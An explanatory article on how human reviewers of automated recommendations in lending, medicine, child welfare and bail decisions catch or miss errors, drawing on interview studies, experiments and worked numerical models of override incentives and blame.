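# Human review of automated recommendations when reviewers are under pressure to approve

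## What does a human reviewer of automated recommendations do?

In human review of automated recommendations, software makes a recommendation and a reviewer must accept or change it before it takes effect. The reviewer is the person or committee with the formal power to do this. Banks use this process for loans, insurers for claims and public agencies for benefits. The recommendation can be a score, a rating, a draft or a proposed decision. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation.

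Organisations keep a person in the process partly because software misses facts that a person would notice, but also because customers tend to trust a decision more when a human takes part, and because somebody has to answer for the result. A review can serve the last two purposes without correcting a single mistake. Reviewers also face pressures unrelated to the case. A loan officer may earn more by approving, may have too many files to read closely, or may expect blame for contradicting the system and none for following it. The value of the review under these pressures depends on what the reviewer actually does, and there is a detailed account of this from consumer lending in Germany.

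### A loan application in a German bank

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. Banks involve more people in decisions on larger loans. The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups, then interviewed 19 experts in 13 sessions. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors and representatives of the financial supervisor BaFin and of Schufa, the main German credit agency. The study describes lending as practitioners reported it, and the researchers did not watch reviewers at work or count their overrides.

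An application starts online or at a branch. In a branch, a front-desk advisor helps the customer enter income, debts and other facts in the right fields, because input errors often cause applications to fail. The bank then has two assessments. Its internal rating is based on data it already holds, such as the customer's income, expenses and account history. The external credit score, usually from Schufa, reflects factors such as missed payments, current loans and the number of credit cards.

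The bank's system uses these to calculate the applicant's creditworthiness and displays a recommendation as a traffic light. Green means front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the result is unclear, so the loan officer contacts a risk analyst, who examines the application individually. This is a form of the four-eyes principle, which requires a second person to approve a decision. The analyst considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the system.

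The colour of the light therefore changes the reviewer's job. A risk analyst with a yellow case gets no recommendation and must form their own view, while an advisor with a green or red light already has an answer and needs a reason to disagree with it. Züger and colleagues recommend the yellow light as good practice for other fields. It directs reviewers to the cases where the system is uncertain, but gives no protection against errors the system makes with high confidence.

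Bank staff can also depart from a clear recommendation or bypass the system. One advisor told the interviewers about a couple in which the man had accepted severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance money would easily cover the gap, but the system could not represent this and would have treated him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled a colleague processing a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. The researchers propose adding "special case handling" to the nine roles for humans in automated processes that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors described in 2023.

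The same freedom can hurt an applicant. An advisor described colleagues in the credit department who turned down a sound business customer because the bank had once suffered a default in that sector. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan if the employee had a bad gut feeling about it. Such a feeling is soft information, meaning knowledge about a case that others cannot easily verify, whereas a colleague could check the severance agreement and the pension date. Without repayment records for these exceptions, nobody can tell how often the staff who made them were right. Züger and colleagues left the comparison between fully automated lending and lending with human oversight to later research.

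Interviewees described the recommendation systems as rule-based. Managers decide the rules and IT staff write them into the software; the system does not learn them from past loans, as a machine-learning model would. Some employees who worked with the recommendations every day still called the systems AI, and even some experts overestimated what the software could do. An advisor who thinks the system learns and has taken everything into account has less reason to look for errors than one who knows that the rules ignore severance pay and can therefore tell where the system will go wrong.

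Other European banks have moved beyond fixed rules. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalising from so small a sample, but report that these banks mainly used machine-learning models based on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of splits. According to the banks' own accounts in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the models support human decisions, except for small retail loans, which banks often automate. The banks also disagreed about what "human in the loop" means. At some, it meant only that an employee would explain the credit decision to a customer who asked. That employee can't change the decision and so is not a reviewer in the sense used here.

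### When software prepares the credit file

In corporate lending, the reviewer has more to read and discuss. A banker or analyst writes a credit memorandum setting out the borrower's finances, the main risks and the proposed terms, and a credit committee uses it to make a decision. Software now does part of this preparation. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), a commentary for lawyers, describes a company applying for a revolving credit facility, a loan it can draw on and repay repeatedly. AI may have scored the company, given it a risk rating and compared it with its peers before its banker picks up the phone.

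The commentary also describes how a bank can reach this point without deciding to. A bank buys a tool for spreading, the routine work of putting a borrower's accounts into a standard format. The tool begins to flag how close the borrower is to breaching its covenants, the financial conditions attached to the loan. Next it drafts passages of the memorandum. Portfolio managers come to rely on its alerts, and risk ratings start to change with its output. By then the tool is part of the lending decision, though nobody has updated the credit policy or tested the tool for that purpose. This scenario comes from a lawyer and doesn't measure how many banks this has happened to.

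Evidence on actual use comes mostly from banks and consultants, who have a stake in the technology. In a March 2025 survey by IACPM, a credit portfolio managers' association, and the consultancy McKinsey (2025), every participating institution was testing generative AI somewhere in its credit business, and drafting memoranda was among the most common uses. But in McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, only 12% of North American respondents had deployed any generative AI application in credit. Among banks, 27% were piloting software that synthesises information for credit decisions, and none had fully deployed it.

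HSBC states that it uses generative AI to help write up credit analyses and that this shortens the credit application process. CIO Dive reported from the bank's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that HSBC was also considering how AI might help redesign 50 processes, including credit applications. By 2026 nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks used generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, but that figure covers every purpose, from customer service to coding. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring itself. Most likely, older kinds of model still produce the score, while generative models increasingly write the accompanying text.

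A drafted memorandum is harder to review than a traffic light. An advisor who doubts a red light can check the customer's payslips, but a committee member who reads a memorandum sees the borrower through a selection of facts. If the same tool selected the facts and proposed the rating, the selection will tend to support the rating even when both are wrong. The committee cannot tell from the memorandum which facts were omitted. To examine the rating, it needs someone to return to the borrower's accounts, or at least to know what the tool read and what it left out. Legal 500 therefore advises banks to establish whether a human can override the tool and whether anyone tracks the overrides.

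### What makes a review effective

The number of recommendations a reviewer overrides is a poor measure of the quality of the review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In its most demanding form, oversight also has to limit the risks that human intervention introduces. By this standard, a review is effective if it leaves fewer harmful errors than the recommendations alone would have left, counting any that the reviewer adds.

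Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. The reviewer looks for signs of a problem, and intervenes once the signs seem strong enough. Four outcomes are possible. The reviewer can override a wrong recommendation or let it pass, and can accept a right recommendation or override it by mistake. Two measures follow from this:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override.
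- A wrongful override is an override of a recommendation that was right.

The override rate, by contrast, is the share of all recommendations, right or wrong, that reviewers override. An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Two reviewers, A and B, each receive the same 10,000 recommendations, 300 of them wrong. Each recommendation is either to grant or to refuse a loan, so overriding a wrong one corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error.

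| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 100 |
| Override rate | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 10% | 30% |
| Wrongful overrides | 270 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 540 | 220 |

Reviewer A catches only 10% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 30% for reviewer B, even though A overrides three times as often and so looks more independent. The bank would have made 300 wrong decisions with no reviewer, 220 with B, and 540 with A.

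A still does better than chance. Picking 300 cases at random would catch about nine of the wrong recommendations, and A caught 30. But some ability to spot errors is not enough when errors are rare, because 97 of every 100 recommendations are right and a reviewer can wrongly override any of them.

The count also gives all errors equal weight, though they seldom do equal harm. A loan to someone who cannot repay may cost the bank most of the sum lent, while refusing a good customer costs it the interest and leaves the customer without the money. A's work would prevent as much harm as it causes only if the errors caught were, on average, nine times as harmful as those added. That is conceivable where a few large defaults account for most of the losses, so a bank needs to know which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many.

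A low override rate does not establish rubber-stamping either, which means accepting recommendations without an examination that could have led to an override. B accepts 99% of recommendations after looking for errors. Someone who never opened a file could have a similar rate if they occasionally overrode a recommendation because of an obvious warning on the screen. The two differ in what they would have done if the evidence had pointed the other way. This difference also matters to courts and supervisors when they ask whether a person really made the decision.

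### Pressure to agree and pressure to lend

A reviewer can recognise an error and still let it through. Gaube and colleagues list willingness, authority and skill among the things an overseer needs to intervene, and note that the perceived downsides of intervening affect how people interpret the evidence. Suppose that B's employer starts to demand a long written defence of every override. B's skill has not changed, but B now overrides only the 20 cases where an error seems most certain. All 20 recommendations turn out to be wrong, so B has made no wrongful overrides and has a perfect record on paper. However, the catch rate has fallen from 30% to about 7%, and the bank is left with 280 wrong decisions instead of 220.

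The demand for a written defence is an example of pressure to agree, which is anything that makes a reviewer personally worse off for departing from the recommendation, regardless of what is recommended. Züger and colleagues found that this pressure can come from what they call error culture. Staff who fear serious consequences for an individual wrong decision may be less willing to deviate from the system. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can have the same effect when they reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

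Pressure to lend is anything that rewards granting loans, whether or not the system recommends them. The clearest example is a bonus tied to the volume of new credit. Züger and colleagues expect a reviewer whose promotion or bonus depends on volume to take more risk than one whose reward depends on accurate forecasts. They drew both this factor and error culture from expert interviews, which make it plausible that each affects reviewers but don't show how strongly.

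When the light is green, the pressure to agree with the system and the pressure to lend both favor approval. An advisor who doubts that the customer can repay would have to contradict the system and give up the commission, so a wrongly recommended loan meets very little resistance. When the light is red, the two pressures conflict. If the system had recommended refusing the man with the severance pay, fear of blame would have given his advisor a reason to let the refusal stand, and a volume bonus would have given the same advisor a reason to contest it. The bonus would have helped to correct an error in his case, but it would give the advisor just as much reason to override a correct refusal of an applicant who really had no income. A yellow light gives the analyst no recommendation to agree with, so the pressure to lend can act alone, although the score on the screen may still influence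 the decision.

The two pressures therefore lead to different errors. Reviewers under pressure to agree leave both wrong approvals and wrong refusals in place. Reviewers under pressure to lend also leave wrong approvals in place, but they overturn some refusals, both wrong and right. If staff approve nearly every green case, the bank cannot tell from this which pressure they are under, or whether the recommendations were simply good. Red cases are more informative, because a reviewer who wants the commission will act differently on them from one who wants to avoid blame. Even a reviewer under neither pressure can miss errors through automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong.

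## How well do reviewers catch wrong recommendations when nobody presses them?

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject automated advice that would have improved the decision. Both tendencies appear even when no employer pressures reviewers to accept or reject advice, so judging the effect of pressure requires comparing it with what reviewers do without it.

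### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers from two professions that already use automated recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the applicants. Each applicant did sums for five minutes and then played a lending game. The applicant borrowed 100 points, which a project turned into 300, and chose how many of the 300 to send back to the lender.

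The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans.

The reviewers were 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources (HR). Some worked without AI, some with the fair AI and some with the generic AI. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The screen listed the applicants' characteristics, and the two AI groups also saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants performed,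 so a banker earned what that borrower had sent back. Nobody earned more for agreeing with the AI or for lending more often.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), compares the results of participants' choices with those they would have achieved by always following the AI.

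| Average result per chosen applicant | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid, participants' own choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid, if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums completed, participants' own choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums completed, if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Participants without AI did no better than chance at choosing applicants, and access to the AI did not improve their choices. Most would have earned more by following its recommendations. This advantage is probably overstated, however, because the researchers had no separate test group, so the models graded applicants from the same group of 528 whose results they were trained on.

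Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning, and rated it no less fair. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, while the generic AI's grades shifted their choices towards men and away from Italians. The two publications differ on the extent of this shift. The conference paper reports a bias against women overall, while the detailed analysis in the report finds this reversal mainly among male participants.

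These reviewers rejected almost half of even the strongest recommendations, but their rejections depended little on whether the advice was good. As a result, they lost most of its benefit and still took on part of its bias. Asking them would not have revealed this, because participants who said they had relied on the AI had not followed it more often than the others.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the result as algorithm aversion. The data are consistent with that, but participants had very little to check the recommendations against, because they saw the same facts the model used and could not talk to an applicant or ask for a document.

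The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards, and several complained about this. They wanted to know, for example, whether an applicant was married or what kind of housing the applicant lived in. They believed they could judge individual cases better than the AI, especially where soft information mattered. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how the decisions had turned out.

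The interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. When asked about a discriminatory recommendation, one banker wondered whose perspective he should take, then answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but they brought up their employer's interests themselves, even though no employer took part in the experiment.

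### Physicians who give up a right answer

Studies of physicians provide clearer evidence of automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone. They then saw the model's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could then revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

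Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) where they had been right and the model was wrong. They did so more often when they thought that no source supported the model (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought that at least one did (8 of 23). The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, and a physician already inclined to believe the model may have read its sources more generously.

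The same physicians also rejected good advice. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 64.3% of cases. They therefore wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice about a third of the time each, so the same people can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists did much worse. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating in 82.3% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

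Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch wrong recommendations. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In a field experiment reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), 228 evaluators screened proposals for a social-innovation competition, some with AI advice. Written reasons made the evaluators more likely to follow the advice on criteria that called for personal judgement. Software that drafts credit memoranda poses a similar risk.

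### What a person adds to the system

The dermatologists did better with the model than without it, but an effective review also has to improve on the system working alone.

Physicians often add less to AI diagnoses than one might expect. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, whether they saw its assessment before or after making their own. But physicians with AI still did not prove superior to the AI alone.

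The pattern extends beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to outperform both.

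A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still improve its decisions, but only by intervening at the right moments. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested whether people do this, and they summarise the experiment in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs). In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict from short profiles how other people had performed in a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other humans. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that both were equally accurate on average.

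When students had to accept the model's advice unchanged, 66% preferred the model. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust its estimate, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. The students mostly let through the large errors that a reviewer is there to stop. They were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust it, they changed it by less.

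With the model's advice alone, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant, and the participants were students guessing at maths scores, not experts. Like the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, they had nothing in the profile to check the estimate against.

### Screeners who caught the errors

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did have something to check the recommendations against. They decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county will investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who doesn't want an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

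For some time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the model. Certain database queries returned zero instead of a family's actual history, so some scores were too low or too high. Researchers could not ethically have created such errors on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

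Workers overrode 34% of all "mandatory" labels by not sending the case for investigation, and 43% of the wrong ones, a modest difference. They were much better at recognising scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the others.

The results of the investigations support the reviewers' judgement. Among investigated families with scores in the same range, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. These results are a useful check because the recalculated score is itself only a prediction, and a reviewer who agrees with it could still be wrong about the family.

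De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the workers' access to other information and their prior experience. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the model had received a zero. They had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and they leave open whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

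The supervisor approval step put some pressure on workers in Allegheny, and workers there have described being pressed to follow the tool. Some overrides in the data were not corrections of errors, since workers also consider recent investigations and scarce resources. Even so, the workers separated good scores from bad ones better than the bankers or the students did. It helped that the fault corrupted facts they could look up. An error in how a model weighs correct facts would have been harder to find.

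### Why reviewers miss rare errors

In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A credit system that works well may be wrong in only a few cases out of a hundred, and reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, known from experiments in which people search images for a target that seldom appears.

Part of the effect is reasonable. A reviewer who wants to minimise mistakes should override when the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right, given the evidence. By Bayes' rule,

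odds that it is wrong = odds before looking × strength of the evidence,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the reviewer would be to see it if the recommendation were wrong than if it were right. If 30% of recommendations are wrong, the odds before looking are 3 to 7, and evidence with a strength of about 2.3 is enough to justify an override. If 3% are wrong, the odds are 3 to 97, and the evidence needs a strength of about 32. The same odd-looking payslip can justify an override in one bank and not in another.

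An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the strength of the warning signs follows a bell curve, and the curve for wrong recommendations is centered two standard deviations above the curve for right ones. If 30% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who uses the best threshold for overriding catches 72% of the wrong ones. Now suppose the bank improves its system so that only 300 of 10,000 recommendations (3%) are wrong, while the reviewer's skill stays the same.

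| 10,000 recommendations, 300 wrong | Errors caught | Wrongful overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Reviewer keeps the old threshold | 215 | 750 | 835 |
| Reviewer uses the best new threshold | 69 | 30 | 261 |

The reviewer now does best by catching only 23% of the errors. Trying to catch as many as before would do more harm than having no reviewer at all. This calculation treats a missed error and a wrongful override as equally harmful. If a missed error does ten times as much harm, the reviewer should accept more false alarms, and the best catch rate rises to about 66%. A low catch rate is therefore not always the reviewer's fault, but it limits how effective the organisation can claim the review is.

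The rest of the effect comes from reduced attention. A loan officer who has opened hundreds of files without finding a mistake learns that checking rarely turns one up, and starts to check less closely. This makes the reviewer less able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, as well as less willing to override them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice on medical consultations, warns that highly accurate answers can make errors more likely to go unnoticed.

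Reviewers may catch few rare errors, but it is hard to blame rarity alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with lung pathologists in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about 2%. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120, and ended with the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 93. They had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 12 of those 93, and had also been wrong without the AI in the other 81. Most of the misses came from cases that were difficult for both the pathologists and the AI, and a reviewer with the same weakness as the system would miss such cases however common they were.

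### When each failure is likely

Whether reviewers are more likely to accept bad advice or reject good advice depends partly on the kind of question they have to answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading a scan or finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle establish the answer at the time. Most findings of algorithm aversion come from forecasts of what people will do, where even the best model is often wrong. The results for the physicians and the Joint Research Centre's participants fit this pattern.

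A credit review involves both forecasting whether the applicant will repay and checking whether the stated income is correct. If reviewers in banks also treat forecasts and facts differently, a loan officer may be too sceptical of the score and too trusting of the data displayed beside it, even though the data are the easiest part to check.

*Believing or doubting*, Barot's 2024 review for the French data protection authority, finds that people follow a system more when they have little time, little experience of the task or strong doubts about the case. They resist it when it contradicts an opinion they already hold, and after they have seen it make mistakes. In one set of forecasting experiments, people who had watched an algorithm err preferred human forecasts with up to twice the error. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment resisted even though they got no feedback, which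 suggests that people have some distrust of a system before they see it make mistakes.

The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but Barot notes that experts can become too confident to accept good advice. A bank that assigns reviews to senior staff may therefore find that they accept fewer wrong recommendations but reject more correct ones.

Some apparent deference to machines is deference to whatever advice comes first. In a 2021 experiment that Barot describes, doctors received advice labelled as coming from either AI or a human. Bad advice made their diagnoses worse under both labels, perhaps because they read it before forming their own view. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but they still gave up the right answer in about a third of the cases where the model was wrong.

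## Why would a reviewer accept a recommendation they doubt?

The bankers, students and dermatologists in these experiments did not have to answer to anyone for rejecting a recommendation. A loan officer who rejects one at work may have to fill in a form, keep a customer waiting and explain the decision if the loan goes bad. Even an attentive reviewer can accept a recommendation they believe is probably wrong to avoid these burdens.

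### The override threshold

A simple model makes the reviewer's stakes explicit. Let p be the reviewer's probability that the recommendation is wrong. Three other quantities matter:

- B is the reviewer's personal benefit from correcting an error, including any blame they avoid by not letting it through.
- C is the reviewer's personal cost of a wrongful override.
- k is the cost of any override, right or wrong, such as forms, delay or a supervisor's displeasure.

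If accepting the recommendation counts as zero, an override brings B with probability p, costs C with probability 1 − p, and costs k in either case. It pays the reviewer when

pB − (1 − p)C − k > 0,

which is the same as

p > (C + k) / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the override threshold. The organisation has a threshold too, based on its own gains and losses. The table uses invented values.

| | B | C | k | Overrides when p exceeds |
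|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank wants | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9% |
| Reviewer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Same reviewer, if overriding cost nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Same reviewer, if overriding cost more | 2 | 1 | 2 | never |

When p is between 9% and 67%, the reviewer accepts a recommendation that the bank would want them to override. If p is 50%, an override gains the bank 4.5 on average but leaves the reviewer 0.5 worse off. Abolishing the forms would lower the reviewer's threshold to 33%, still well above the bank's, because the reviewer receives only a fifth of the benefit of a correction. Once k reaches B, the reviewer gains nothing by correcting even an error they are certain of.

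The gap between the bank and the reviewer is wider when measured by the evidence each requires. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, the odds of an error before the reviewer looks are 1 to 49. By Bayes' rule, the bank would want an override once the evidence is about 5 times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right, while the reviewer waits until it is 98 times as likely.

The formula can also include a commission on new loans. The officer earns it whether or not the recommendation was right, so it raises k when the system recommends approval and lowers k when the system recommends refusal.

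### Whether to read the file

The reviewer also has to decide whether to look for errors in the first place. Suppose that 2% of recommendations are wrong, that reading a file reveals an error 80% of the time, and that it never raises a false alarm. The reviewer in the table gains 1 from each correction, which is the benefit of 2 minus the override cost of 1. Reading a file is therefore worth

0.02 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.016

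to the reviewer. If one unit equals an hour of the reviewer's time, this justifies spending 58 seconds on a file. The bank gains 10 from each correction, so for the bank the same reading is worth 0.16, or almost ten minutes. A reviewer who signs after one minute may be doing exactly what their own stakes favour.

Reading becomes less valuable as the system improves. When 1% of recommendations are wrong, it is worth only 29 seconds of the reviewer's time. Its value also falls as overriding becomes more burdensome, and reaches zero when k equals B, because a reviewer who would not correct an error has no reason to look for one. The burden of overriding can therefore stop reviewers from forming the doubts that would have led them to override.

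The model leaves out professional duty. Many people would feel uncomfortable signing a file they had not read, even if nobody could find out. If avoiding that discomfort is worth 0.1 to a reviewer, it justifies another six minutes of reading, several times as much as the personal gain from finding errors justifies. Incentives this weak may matter little to a conscientious reviewer with enough time.

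The model also assumes that p is a sensible estimate. If it isn't, a lower threshold can make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied judges who set bail, the conditions on which a defendant leaves jail before trial, and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion. Discouraging such overrides might have improved the results.

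Finally, the model rests on the assumption that every error is discovered. In lending, a default is visible, but nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An officer who wrongly overrides a recommendation to approve will therefore seldom hear about it, while one who wrongly overrides a recommendation to refuse may have to explain a bad loan. On this reasoning, fear of blame should discourage officers more from overriding refusals than from overriding approvals.

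### How a recommendation shifts blame

A recommendation can change both B and C. If following it protects the reviewer when things go wrong, correcting an error spares them less blame, so B falls. If contradicting it exposes them to blame, a wrongful override hurts them more, so C rises. Either change raises the threshold for overriding, as long as B is greater than k.

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) work out what happens when C rises. Their decision-maker chooses between a risky and a safe action, such as granting or refusing a loan, and wants the same outcomes as the organisation, except that going against the recommendation and being wrong brings an extra loss. An audit or a public backlash could cause this loss. So could loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, if people measure losses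 relative to the recommended action. The pressure can therefore exist even when no employer intends it.

Suppose, for example, that the bank loses 1 by refusing a good customer and 4 by granting a loan that defaults. The officer should grant the loan if the probability of default is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the officer faces an additional penalty of 5 for a default if the system had shown a red light. The officer's limit for red-light applicants drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. The officer then refuses applicants whose risk they put at 15% after considering everything, including the red light, although the bank would gain by lending to them.

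McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty makes people follow a given recommendation at least as often and never improves the organisation's results. The effect is greatest where decisions are hard, because an override then has a high risk of being wrong whatever the reviewer knows. A recommendation can be worse than none. For example, an officer might be right 90% of the time alone, and the system 60%. If the penalty is large enough that the officer always follows the system, accuracy falls to 60%. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which gives German banks another reason to use a yellow light.

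### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Kentucky provides an unusual test of whether a recommendation affects decisions beyond the information it contains. From March 2011 the state used a fixed checklist to classify defendants as low, moderate or high risk. A court officer described each case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided on bail within minutes. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but the state calculated risk the same way as before.

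*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analyzed about 131,000 cases and found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released on these terms rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. The share did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase may have come from that information. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. She also found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a checklist.

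Forms and delays cannot explain much of this. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk", so k was close to zero. Albright argues instead that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release.

However, she did not measure blame or ask judges about it, and the results have other possible explanations. Judges may have wanted to follow the legislature whether or not doing so protected them from blame. They also kept much of their independence, and still required money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

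Judicial elections change how much scrutiny judges face while the algorithm stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. This is consistent with judges fearing blame for contradicting a warning, but they may also have become harsher to please voters.

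### How outsiders judge a reviewer who disagrees

Experiments with mock jurors measure blame directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged malpractice claims against a radiologist. In one of the two cases, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The researchers varied what they told participants about the AI.

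| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but fared much worse with jurors after disagreeing with an AI that was right than after agreeing with one that was wrong. In the model's terms, disagreeing raised C, while agreeing lowered B by giving some protection. That protection grew when jurors knew that the AI makes mistakes. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

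Blame may also depend on how the reviewer works. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* (2026) describes a follow-up study with nearly 300 mock jurors, again involving a brain bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. About 75% found fault with the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A reviewer who can show that they examined the case separately may therefore face less blame for disagreeing.

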